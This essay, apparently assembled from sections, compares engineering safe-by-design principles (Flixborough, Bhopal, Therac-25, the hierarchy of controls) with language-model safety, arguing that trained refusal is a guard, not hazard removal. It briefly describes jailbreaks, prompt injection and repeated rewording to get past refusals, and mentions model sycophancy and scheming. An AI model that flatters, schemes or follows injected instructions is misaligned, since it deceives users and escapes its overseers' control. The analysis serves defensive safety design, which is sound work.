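# Safe-by-design principles in engineering and what they would require of language-model safety training

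## What engineers mean by designing a hazard out

Safety by design means choosing a design in which a danger is absent or small while a product or plant is still being planned, rather than accepting the danger and surrounding it with protective devices and rules. Chemical engineers developed the idea most fully, after a series of explosions and toxic leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and versions of it now appear in machinery standards and workplace guidance. In 2023 the computer scientists Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt argued that the training that teaches language models (the systems behind chatbots) to refuse dangerous requests is not safe by design.

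Engineers use the words hazard, risk and guard more strictly than everyday speech does. A hazard is a property or condition of a system that can cause harm, whether or not it ever does. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) gives as examples the toxicity of chlorine gas, the energy in a cylinder of compressed air and the spinning blade of a lawn mower. A hazard belongs to a material or to the conditions of its use, so removing it requires changing one or the other. Risk is how likely a harm is, combined with how bad it would be. A guard is anything added to contain a hazard that is still present, such as a relief valve, a filter or an interlock, which is a device that stops a machine from running in an unsafe state. A guard can greatly reduce the risk without reducing the hazard, since chlorine is equally toxic however many valves contain it.

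### Flixborough and Kletz's four moves

On 1 June 1974, an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical works near the village of Flixborough, in the east of England. It killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaged 1,821 houses. The works made a raw material for nylon, and one step reacted cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, with air. *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the report of the court of inquiry, describes what happened.

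Cyclohexane flowed downhill through a chain of six reactors at 155 °C and a pressure of 8.8 kilograms per square centimetre. In late March staff found a crack about six feet long in the fifth reactor. They removed the reactor and bridged the gap with a bent 20-inch pipe between two flexible bellows. The only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor, and nobody calculated whether the bellows could withstand the sideways forces. The engineers checked the assembly for leaks at 9 kilograms per square centimetre, below the 11 at which the plant's safety valves would open. The court thought a test to the British Standard would almost certainly have broken the assembly and so averted the disaster. After two months the pipe tore loose, and the escaping cyclohexane formed a vapour cloud that exploded with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT.

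The safety valves made no difference, because the bypass could fail at pressures well below the one that opened them. The court blamed the bypass and found no evidence that the plant's original design carried an unacceptable risk. Why the pipe failed that day is still disputed. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* recounts that laboratory work for the British safety regulator in 2000 supported a rival theory, that water mixed with the hot cyclohexane and caused a sudden jump in pressure.

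Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, asked why so much cyclohexane had been there to escape, a question that matters whatever broke the pipe. Only 6 percent of it reacted on each pass through the plant, so the operators had to recover and recirculate the other 94 percent, as he explained in Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* (2009). Kletz gave a lecture on the subject in 1977 and published it in 1978 as "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He wanted designers to ask whether a plant needed its large stocks of flammable or toxic material, and its high temperatures and pressures, before they considered how to control them. Kletz complained in 2009 that the official inquiry had missed this idea, but the court came close to it. It wrote that money spent on making the original plant safer might in many cases bring a better return than elaborate safety systems,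 though it left the profession to investigate the matter.

Kletz and his successors sorted the ways of reducing a hazard into a short list. The now common names for them (minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify) come from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body.

Minimising means keeping so little of a dangerous material that it would hardly matter if all of it escaped. Hendershot describes a European company that used phosgene, a poison gas, to make fine chemicals, and stored many tons of it between two processes. Its engineers developed a continuous process that made phosgene only when the plant needed it and fed it straight to the point of use, with no storage. Smaller equipment can have the same effect. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz pointed out that 20,000 tonnes a year can in theory pass through a pipe five centimetres wide, which leaks far more slowly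 than a large vessel and which an operator can shut with one valve. At Flixborough, minimising would have meant smaller reactors or a better rate of conversion, which was hard to achieve. One company started research on it but gave up when it realised that the industry already had excess capacity.

Substitution replaces a dangerous material or reaction with a milder one. For many years manufacturers made acrylate esters, which are used in paints and plastics, from acetylene, carbon monoxide and hydrogen chloride, with nickel carbonyl as a catalyst. Between them, these chemicals are explosive, poisonous, corrosive and probably carcinogenic. Most producers now start from propylene, which is flammable but has few of the other hazards. Sometimes the milder material works less well. Plants that purify helium pass it over very cold carbon, which can trap oxygen and explode. Silica gel, which cannot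 burn, can replace the carbon but is less efficient. Nypro had done the opposite. Its first plant made the same intermediate from phenol, and the company switched to hot cyclohexane with the expansion finished in 1972, a change that in the court's words "introduced a new dimension" to safety.

Where the hazardous material has to stay, a designer can moderate it, which means using it in a weaker form or under milder conditions. Alfred Nobel did this in 1867 when he made dynamite by soaking nitroglycerine into an inert solid. Hendershot describes a plant that switched from pure ammonia to a 28 percent solution in water, which cut the distance a dangerous cloud would travel after a leak by a factor of up to ten. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, apply the same principle to Nypro. The cyclohexane there was far above its normal boiling point, so it flashed into vapour when it escaped,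 and a cooler liquid would have done much less damage.

Simplifying a design removes equipment and steps that give people chances to make mistakes. One company redesigned its methyl acetate process so that three columns replaced nine columns and a reactor, which also eliminated many pipes, flanges and instruments that could leak or fail. In one of Kletz's own examples, two valves on different floors need two people, who can misunderstand each other. Putting the valves side by side lets one person work both. He also applied the idea to the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA lost in 1986 after a rubber seal failed between two sections of a booster rocket. Engineers improved the seal, but Kletz asked whether the rocket needed to be in sections.

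### The order of preference

Several professions have turned this preference into a ranked list. One of the best known, the *Hierarchy of Controls* from the American workplace-health institute NIOSH, has five levels, from elimination at the top down to personal protective equipment. ISO 12100, the international standard for the safety of machinery, requires designers to take three steps in order: make the design itself safe, then add safeguards such as fixed covers and emergency stops, and only then deal with the remaining risks through warnings and instructions. Chemical engineers classify measures as inherent, passive, active or procedural. The lists match only roughly, since ISO 12100 is written for the maker of a machine and NIOSH's hierarchy for the employer who runs it. Hendershot's lawn mower example shows how they correspond.

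| NIOSH | ISO 12100 | Process industry | On a lawn mower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination, substitution | Inherently safe design | Inherent | A string trimmer in place of the steel blade |
| Engineering controls | Safeguarding | Passive | The metal deck that covers the blade |
| Engineering controls | Safeguarding | Active | A switch that disengages the blade when the user lets go |
| Administrative controls, protective equipment | Information for use | Procedural | Training the user to wear steel-toed shoes |

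Each step down this table is less reliable because more things have to work. With no steel blade, nothing has to work. The deck works just by being there, but someone can take it off. The switch needs a handle, a linkage and a clutch to respond as soon as the user lets go. The shoes work only if the user owns them and puts them on every time. Kletz drew the same contrast for fire. A material that does not burn needs no attention. Fire insulation has no moving parts, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. A water spray needs someone or something to turn it on, and even then the valves may stick.

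Suppose an interlock consists of a sensor, a controller and a valve, each of which works 99 times in 100, independently of the others. The interlock works only when all three do, which happens about 97 times in 100 (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97), so it fails about three times as often as any one of its parts. Good engineering can make such failures very rare but can't eliminate them. Added controls also need maintenance and trained operators for the whole life of the plant, as the standard handbook *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* warns, and their quality can decay over that time.

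Hendershot writes that the ranking by reliability usually holds, though not always, and that almost every plant needs measures from all four classes. Engineers may also classify the same measure differently. Some would call a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction inherently safer, and others would call it passive protection. Hendershot later wrote in CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, that the label was unimportant as long as the design was right.

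Elimination and substitution are often the simplest and cheapest options while a process is still being developed, and the hardest to introduce once it exists. *Safety Through Design* (1999), edited by Wayne Christensen and Fred Manuele for the National Safety Council in the United States, takes this as its main theme. It calls for designers in every industry to analyse hazards and assess risks at the concept stage, while design changes are still cheap, so that safety managers have less to retrofit later. NIOSH runs a similar programme, and its *Prevention through Design Process* recommends formal design reviews in which workers, managers and safety specialists look for ways to move up the hierarchy, preferring controls that need little or no human action once they are in place.

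### Protection against errors in the calculation

Removing hazards is one of four practices that Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, found in general use across engineering. Engineers also build in safety factors. A bridge with a safety factor of 2, for example, can carry twice the greatest load it should ever meet. They use negative feedback to make a system shut itself down when something breaks or the operator loses control. For example, a train stops if the driver lets go of the handle. They also arrange several independent barriers in a chain, so that if one fails the next is still intact. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, later collected 24 principles from the literature and grouped them similarly, under inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards.

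Hansson rejects the definition of a safe design as one that makes the calculated risk as small as possible. Under that definition, double strength or a third barrier looks wasteful when the calculations show that less is enough. He relies on a distinction from decision theory between risk, where the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where they are not, as in choosing between two dinner parties. (Risk has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of safety engineering.) Engineers know the failure rates of some components well, but they have no meaningful figure for how people will behave around a new device. Drivers with better brakes, for example, have tended to drive faster or brake later.

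Safety factors are his clearest case. Textbooks of structural mechanics give five reasons for having them:

- loads may be higher than expected
- materials may be worse than expected
- the theory of how the structure fails may be imperfect
- it may fail in a way nobody knows about
- someone may have made a mistake

Statistics can describe how loads and materials vary, at least in the middle of the range, but they help little at the extremes, where failures occur. Test data are often too sparse to show which of two probability curves is right, and curves that agree closely in the middle can differ enormously in the tails. No probability curve covers a wrong theory, an unknown mechanism or a designer's blunder. A calculation cannot account for the chance that it is itself mistaken, but extra strength protects a bridge even when the calculation is wrong.

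Hansson makes the same case for barriers using the example of ships. The Titanic's hull had sixteen compartments, four of which could flood without danger. People believed it was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson then imagines a shipbuilder offering a truly unsinkable ship. The risk analysis gives a tiny probability of sinking, and lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. The money would plainly save more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should still put the lifeboats in, because the analysis may be wrong, and the result would then be a catastrophe.

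The argument is persuasive for a first spare barrier but less helpful in deciding whether to add a fifth. Any calculation might be mistaken, so the same reasoning could always justify one more barrier. Hansson offers no rule for when to stop and leaves that to the engineer's judgment, which probability can inform but not replace. He does insist that barriers be independent, because an extra barrier protects against an unknown error only if the same error does not also disable that barrier.

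### Bhopal and the Therac-25

The chemical industry's worst accident happened at a plant with several safety barriers. Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary made pesticides at Bhopal from methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid that boils at 39 °C and gives off heat when it meets water. According to Broughton's *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (2005), the plant at first had approval only to mix pesticides from ready-made components, including fairly small imported quantities of methyl isocyanate. Competition later led the company to make its own ingredients. By 1984 it was storing a large quantity of the chemical in tanks on a site zoned for light industry.

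On the night of 2 December 1984 water got into one of the tanks and the contents began to heat up. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) gives the state of each defence:

- A refrigeration system should have kept the liquid at or below 0 °C and slowed the reaction. The plant had moved it to another area.
- A scrubber should have neutralised escaping vapour with caustic soda. It was not running, although the caustic was warm the next morning, so a little of the gas may have reacted there.
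- A flare tower should have burned whatever got past the scrubber. It was out of service because of a corroded pipe.
- A curtain of water should have caught the rest. It was too small for a release of this size, and it too had corroded.

The tank's safety valve opened shortly after midnight, as it should under high pressure, and released more than 40 tons of gas over a poor and crowded neighbourhood. The Council puts the immediate deaths at close to 3,800. The British safety regulator, HSE, gives about 2,000 deaths within a short period in *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, and says the true number is uncertain because people went on dying for years. It also says that the flare had been out of use for about three months and that nobody had recognised it was critical.

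The four defences relied on different means (cold, caustic soda, fire and water), but they failed together because all of them depended on the same management, which had reduced staff and let maintenance slide. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or weakness defeats several protective layers at once. Multiplying the failure rates of the four devices, as if they were independent, would have badly underestimated the chance of all four failing together.

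Many investigators have concluded from this that bad management was the root cause, and the Council agrees that serious flaws in management were a root cause. Kletz focused on the tank of methyl isocyanate. The chemical was an intermediate, a substance made in one step and used up in the next, so storing it was convenient but not essential. Kletz wrote in Chemical Processing that if the plant had used it as fast as it made it, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. The two diagnoses are compatible, but Kletz's solution depends less on good management, since a plant with no tank can survive a good deal of neglect. It was also practical, as DuPont began making methyl isocyanate at a site in Texas in 1985 without storing any.

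Safeguards can work when people maintain them. In 2008 a vessel exploded at a pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, near a tank of methyl isocyanate. The owners had foreseen a nearby explosion and installed a shield against flying debris and water cannons to cool the tank. Two people died, but Murphy and Ackroyd credit these measures with preventing a far worse accident. The National Research Council records that the owner, Bayer, still announced the following year that it would cut its storage of the chemical by 80 percent.

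The barriers at Bhopal decayed in use, but the designers of the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, left some out. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The machine could treat a patient with a weak electron beam, or it could fire a beam roughly a hundred times stronger at a metal target that turned it into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The strong beam could kill a patient if the target was not in the way. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent electrical circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave much of that work to the same software that controlled the beam, and some of that software came from older machines.

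Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died of their injuries. In Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor back and changed it to electrons. The magnets that steered the beam took about eight seconds to set, and the program missed any correction that an operator finished within that time. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It often stopped for trivial faults, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and it fired again. The overdose at Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. A counter in the program returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the software skipped its check of the turntable's position whenever the counter was at zero.

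The older Therac-20 also had the Tyler fault in its software, but the fault only blew fuses and hurt nobody, because the hardware prevented the beam from firing. This is an unusually clean comparison, since both machines had the same error and only one had an independent guard. The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion. That estimate is an example of the error Hansson worries about, an error in the calculation itself.

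Both kinds of interlock, hardware and software, are guards. Neither takes away the strong beam, which the machine needs in order to make X-rays.

### Where the principle runs out

One limit of designing hazards out is that the dangerous property is sometimes the useful one. Petrol is valuable because it burns. Hendershot argues in CEP that no refinery process can make petrol without a fire hazard, although a refinery can still hold smaller stocks of it and use simpler equipment. The National Research Council likewise says that hazardous chemicals are often a necessary part of manufacturing. In 1978 Kletz said explicitly that he was not proposing to ban plants with large inventories. He asked only that designers make a low inventory one of their aims.

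A design that is safer with respect to one hazard can introduce another. Water-based paint is less of a fire hazard than solvent-based paint, but microbes can grow in it, so manufacturers add a biocide. Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or flammable gases. In the 1930s manufacturers replaced these with chlorofluorocarbons, which don't burn and have low toxicity but were found decades later to damage the ozone layer. Some home refrigerators now use a flammable gas again, isobutane, in quantities as small as 120 grams. NIOSH therefore advises employers to weigh the new risks of a substitute against the old ones before adopting it. Guards can also introduce hazards. Early car air bags killed some small passengers in collisions they would otherwise have survived.

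Companies may not adopt a safer design even when it is cheaper. Kletz described a compact rotating device called Higee that could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment and greatly reduce the amount of liquid inside. It worked, but very few companies installed it. Distillation was a small part of a project's total cost, and managers did not want to risk delays with unfamiliar machinery for a small saving.

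Hansson also asks what a design should be safe against, and leaves the question open. Society holds a bridge's designers responsible if it falls down, but usually not if people throw objects from it onto boats or criminals use its dark corners. Designers can often fix problems that later users cannot, which is a reason to ask more of them, but they cannot foresee every misuse. Most of the engineering tradition deals with accidents caused by things like corroded pipes and operator mistakes, whereas much of the concern with language models is about people who deliberately look for weaknesses.

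### How a language model is made and attacked

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, using billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. If the collection covers toxic chemistry or methods of breaking into computers, the model can learn those too. A model's capability is what it is able to do as a result of this training, as distinct from what it usually does.

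Safety training comes afterwards. People or other models rate sample answers, and the developers adjust the model to make acceptable answers more likely. The most visible result is refusal. For example, when a user asks how to make a nerve agent, the model declines and may explain why.

A jailbreak is an input that gets round such measures. The attacker might present the request as a scene in a novel, put it in code, or spread it over many harmless-looking questions. If the attempt succeeds, the model gives the answer its training was meant to prevent.

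In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email. When the user asks for a summary, the model may follow the hidden instructions as though the user had given them. The danger is greater when the model can also send messages, run programs or spend money.

Many developers add a classifier, a separate model or component that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or blocked. It can stop a request before it reaches the main model, or an answer before it reaches the user.

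## What the standard asks of a language model

The hazard at Flixborough, a chain of reactors full of hot cyclohexane, was easy to identify. A language model's hazards are harder to identify because the model is a file of numbers, and the harm it can do depends on who uses it, what they ask for and which other programs it can operate. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply safety-engineering methods to AI and begin, as engineers do, by identifying hazards. They find it still unclear which hazardous events the developer of an advanced model should list. The choice matters because a measure that removes one hazard may only guard against another.

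### Three hazards

Dangerous capability is the most familiar candidate. If a model can explain how to make a chemical weapon or can break into a company's network, any user may be able to use that ability by asking, and the harm starts with a user who wants to cause it.

A model's harmful tendencies can cause harm even when nobody misuses it. Language models often flatter users and agree with them instead of telling the truth, which researchers call sycophancy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) links sycophancy to training that rewards answers people approve of. A more serious tendency is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues an aim that its developers did not intend.

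A language model gets its power to act from the tools a developer connects to it, such as an email account or a database. A model that can use such tools to carry out a task is called an AI agent. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar assistant that can list events, change events and send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that discloses the appointment. The leak is possible because the same program can read private events and write to other people. It requires no attacker and no dangerous knowledge in the model.

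The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead divides risks by how harm comes about, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A single hazard described here can therefore fall under more than one of its categories. An agent's power to act, for instance, can cause harm through malicious use if a criminal hijacks the agent, or through malfunction if the agent makes a mistake on its own.

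Withholding the email tool from the calendar assistant removes one way of leaking private events, but it does not affect what the model can tell its user about nerve agents. Data filtering, which means leaving dangerous material out of the text a model is pretrained on, may remove the model's knowledge of that chemistry, but it does not prevent an assistant with email access from leaking private events.

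Safety training is harder to classify because developers use it for two purposes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI companies, lists refusal examples and human feedback as typical methods in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). It says such training should make a model refuse improper requests and also keep to acceptable goals when it works on its own. The training removes a hazard if the model really loses the tendency to deceive, but a model that has learned to refuse questions about nerve agents may still contain the answers, in which case the training has put a guard in front of them.

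The training can also add a hazard, as early air bags did. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a developer who uses human feedback to reduce the risk from weapons knowledge and may have to accept more sycophancy as a result.

### Earlier translations from engineering

Kush Varshney and Homa Alemzadeh made an early attempt to carry the engineering principles over in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016). They took four strategies, close to the ones Hansson described, and looked for the equivalent of each in programs that learn from data:

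- Inherently safe design becomes a model that people can interpret, and one that relies on real causes instead of coincidences in its data.
- Safety reserves become training objectives that go beyond average accuracy.
- Safe fail becomes a rule that people label the difficult or rare cases.
- Procedural safeguards become careful design of what the user sees, together with open data that outsiders can examine.

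Varshney and Alemzadeh also distinguished applications where a low average error is enough from those where safety matters and it is not. The hazard they consider is mainly a bad prediction, such as a wrong decision about a patient. This describes much of what can go wrong with an AI agent, but it describes dangerous capability poorly. When someone asks how to make a nerve agent, the correct answer is the harmful one, so a more accurate model is more dangerous.

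*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* applies the hierarchy to today's models. It starts from the international guide that many safety standards are based on, which has the same three steps as ISO 12100, and ranks measures by where they act. Measures on the training data come first because they resemble inherently safe design. Measures on the model come second, followed by measures on the system around it and then on the wider world of users and regulators.

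The ranking is a reasonable first approximation, but the stage at which a measure acts is a poor guide to its effect on a hazard. Withholding the email tool eliminates a hazard, yet it ranks third of four because it counts as a change to the system. A filter on training data ranks first even if it misses half of what it should catch. *Open Problems* itself reports early evidence suggesting that data measures can keep a model ignorant of a complex scientific field but can't rid it of simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

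Another approach is to adopt engineers' methods for finding hazards before adopting their remedies. One such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, who also reconstructed the Therac-25 accidents. Engineers use it to find harm that can arise from interactions between parts, even when no part has broken. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) tries STPA on a chatbot that recommends walking trails, treating its language model as an unreliable component.

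They began with the 20 groups the chatbot might affect, including walkers and local businesses. For each group, they listed what it values and turned those values into possible losses, 145 in total. They worked back from the losses to 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. One was that the chatbot might send people to ecologically sensitive areas, or out in dangerous conditions. A language model did much of the listing, and people judged the results. Using the model for the hazard step cost less than two dollars.

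Next they designed controls and asked what would happen if each one were missing, wrong, late, out of order, too long or too short. Their first design failed this test. It included a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot, but nothing ensured that an operator would check it regularly or keep checking after too many alerts. This kind of fault is familiar from Bhopal, where the flare had been out of use for months before the leak.

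STPA is good at finding such gaps, but it does not by itself favour removing hazards over adding controls. It counts "the system has no dashboard" as a hazard, although under the stricter definition of a hazard this is a missing guard, and most of the remedies Hong and colleagues chose were additional controls.

Doshi and colleagues took the same analysis of the calendar assistant further towards removing the hazard. To prevent loss of privacy, they derived a rule that no email may contain information private to someone other than its recipient, and they want a separate program to enforce it on every use of a tool. They then wrote a mathematical model of the assistant and had software search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search soon found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the assistant could still move a meeting and tell the participants. This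 result covers only the mathematical model. A real assistant would also need correct labels on what is private, and the enforcing program was still only planned.

### What an attacker changes

Engineers usually treat failures as chance events. The interlock in the earlier example failed about 3 times in 100, and nobody was trying to make it fail. A low average failure rate gives much less protection against an attacker, who can look for the cases that fail.

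Suppose a safeguard fails on one harmful request in a thousand, at random. A person who asks once has a 0.1 percent chance of getting through. After a thousand different wordings, the chance is about 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and after five thousand, which a simple program can send, it is above 99 percent. This calculation understates the risk, because real attackers learn from their failures instead of trying wordings at random. Once one attacker finds a method that works, others can copy it.

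Doshi and colleagues make this point about auxiliary models that screen an agent's actions. Such models raise the chance of catching an attack, but a persistent attacker may need only one success and can tailor the attempt to the defence. Multiplying the failure rates of several layers is also less justified than it is for machinery, because an attacker has every reason to look for a weakness common to all of them. The four defences at Bhopal faced no such search when water entered the tank.

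Safety factors are difficult to transfer to language models for a similar reason. A bridge designer can study the traffic and make the bridge twice as strong as that traffic requires, because drivers do not load their lorries to break it. But people who write jailbreaks design their prompts to get past a model's safety training. Developers also have no accepted unit for stating that a model can resist twice the worst prompt it will receive.

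This may not be the designer's responsibility. Hansson asked "safe against what?" and left the answer open for criminals and terrorists too. A developer could argue from his bridge example that someone who deliberately tricks a model, like someone who throws stones from a bridge, is responsible for what follows.

That argument works for some misuse, such as a fraudster using a model to correct the spelling in a letter, but it is weak for jailbreaks. Jailbreaks exploit a chatbot's whole function, which is answering requests, whereas throwing stones has little to do with what a bridge is for. A refusal that works only when people ask honestly is a failed safeguard. Developers cannot foresee each jailbreak, but they know people will keep writing them, and most chatbot users cannot change the model themselves.

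### Where trained refusal belongs

The table shows how the main measures address the three hazards. "Guard" means that the hazard remains but something contains it, and "procedural" means that safety depends on what people do.

| Measure | Dangerous capability | Harmful tendency | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes or shrinks it, if the filter misses little | Little lasting effect so far | No effect |
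| Unlearning | Aims to remove it, often only suppresses it | Not the usual aim | No effect |
| Safety training | Guard (disputed) | Reduces it at the source | Guard |
| Classifier | Guard | Guard | Guard |
| Withholding a tool or permission | Little effect | Limits the damage | Removes or shrinks it |
| Asking the user to confirm an action | Little effect | Procedural | Procedural |
| Usage rules and documentation | Procedural | Procedural | Procedural |

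Trained refusal is the disputed entry. The case for calling it inherently safe design is that the developer has changed the product itself. There is no separate device that staff could switch off or allow to corrode, and every copy of the model has the same training. On this view, refusal has the durability that engineers value in inherent measures and belongs well above a classifier added afterwards.

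The opposing case starts from how models learn to refuse. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that developers must specify the right response and identify the requests that call for it. The model must then generalize to new requests, and it can err by refusing harmless ones or answering ones it should refuse. They also distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it, and conclude that training on examples or human preferences mostly suppresses it, so a better attack can still bring it out.

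Like an interlock, refusal has to detect the danger and then stop the process, and either step can fail. Detection is the easier target because whether a request is acceptable often depends on context, and attackers supply a false context, for instance by presenting a harmful request as material for a class. Refusal is still a guard even though it is built into the model, just as the software checks in the Therac-25 were guards built into the machine.

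A defender of refusal might reply that society trusts pharmacists on much the same basis. They know a great deal about poisons, but their character and training are protection enough. The comparison has some merit, and it explains why developers care so much about a model's general disposition as well as its list of forbidden topics. But a pharmacist can see who is asking and can remember that the same customer came in yesterday with a different story. With a model, an attacker can also put the same question to a thousand identical copies and keep the one answer that helps.

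Trained refusal is therefore a guard against dangerous capability, though an unusually well integrated one. Training against harmful tendencies has a better claim to inherent safety, because it acts on the hazard itself. But so far it has reduced the hazard without eliminating it, which in Kletz's terms is closer to moderating a hazard than to removing it. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research that cut scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent by training a model to reason about written safety rules.

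Such labels are useful for language models because they indicate how a measure is likely to fail, although Hendershot thought them unimportant as long as the design was right. A developer who classifies refusal as inherent safety may see less need for backup safeguards.

### Four questions to put to any measure

The engineering standard comes down to four questions that apply to every measure in the table:

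1. How much harm is possible if every guard fails?
2. Does safety depend on recognising the dangerous case?
3. Would perfect execution of the method still leave a weakness?
4. Can anyone show that the hazard is absent?

Kletz's question about the chemical tank was how much harm is possible. For a chatbot, answering it means finding out what a determined user could get from the model with no refusals and no classifiers. For an agent, it means listing everything its tools let it do. A calendar assistant that can only read events can do little harm, while one that can also send email and spend money could do much more, however well it is trained.

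Refusals and classifiers have to recognise a dangerous request every time, however the attacker words it, whereas a string trimmer does not need to recognise a foot. Data filtering also depends on recognition, since someone has to identify the dangerous documents, and Siddiqui and colleagues warn that the filter has to catch nearly all of them. But the developer filters the data before release and can check the results again, and an attacker cannot keep rewording a request until the filter misses it.

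The question of whether a method would fail even if carried out perfectly comes from the 2023 argument by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. It distinguishes bad work, which more effort fixes, from a bad method, which needs a different design. The bypass at Flixborough was bad work, but the problem at Bhopal was the design, because the tank would have held tons of poison even if the staff had maintained every defence perfectly.

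An inspector can easily confirm that a hazardous tank is absent by walking round the plant, and an engineer can often easily confirm that an agent lacks a permission by checking which tools it has. To find out whether a capability is absent, developers mostly have to test what they can get the model to do. *Open Problems* explains that a poor score may mislead them because the testers may allow less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of the system. Nobody yet has such knowledge of the internal workings of a large language model.

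A measure can do badly on all four questions and still be worth having, as Hansson's lifeboats are. The answers show how much of the safety depends on guards, and therefore how much it matters whether the guards are independent and working.

### The same order in law

Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act sets out a version of the hierarchy for companies that provide high-risk AI systems (European Commission, *Article 9*). They must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, then add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks they cannot eliminate. Finally, they must provide information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Providers must also evaluate risks under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which partly answers Hansson's question.

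The duty to design risks out applies only "in as far as technically feasible". The Commission's first draft, from 2021, required providers to reduce risks as far as possible. Legal scholars disagree about whether the final wording lets a provider reject a safer design because it costs too much. The wording also leaves open whether trained refusal meets the duty. It puts eliminating and reducing risks through design in the same step, so a provider could plausibly claim that better safety training is enough, even though the model keeps the dangerous capability.

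Article 9 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. General-purpose models have a separate chapter, so the model behind a chatbot does not fall under Article 9 merely because it is powerful. The Article 9 duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The start date for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as toys, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

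American product-liability law applies a similar preference after someone has suffered harm. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary that many courts draw on, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. A warning is generally no substitute when the maker could reasonably have designed the risk out. Some states instead ask how safe an ordinary consumer would expect the product to be.

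The alternative-design test is more concrete than Article 9(5) because the injured person normally has to point to a design the maker could have used. Whether that design was reasonable depends partly on its cost and on how much usefulness would be lost. For a calendar assistant, the alternative might be a version that cannot put private events into an email. For a chatbot that helped someone make a weapon, it might be a model pretrained without the relevant science. The claim would then depend on whether such a model was practical to build and still useful for ordinary work.

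## Why safety training leaves exploitable weaknesses

A model trained to refuse can still have a dangerous capability, largely because developers reward acceptable answers during safety training but also penalise the model for departing from its original behaviour.

### The training objective

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual method in three steps. Developers first train the pretrained model on examples of good answers. They then have it produce pairs of answers to many requests, and people mark the better answer in each pair. The developers use these choices to build a reward model, a second program that scores answers. The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely people should be to prefer the higher-scoring answer. In the last step, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust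 the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

If the last step pursued reward alone, the model could drift into strange text that the reward model had never seen and scored wrongly. It could also end up giving the same few high-scoring answers every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. For a single request, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives the reply y, p(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. The aim is to maximise

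Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p₀(y)]

where both sums run over all possible replies. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The positive number β sets the price of moving.

The ideal solution takes three steps to find.

1. Since r(y) is the same as β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one: −β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / (p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
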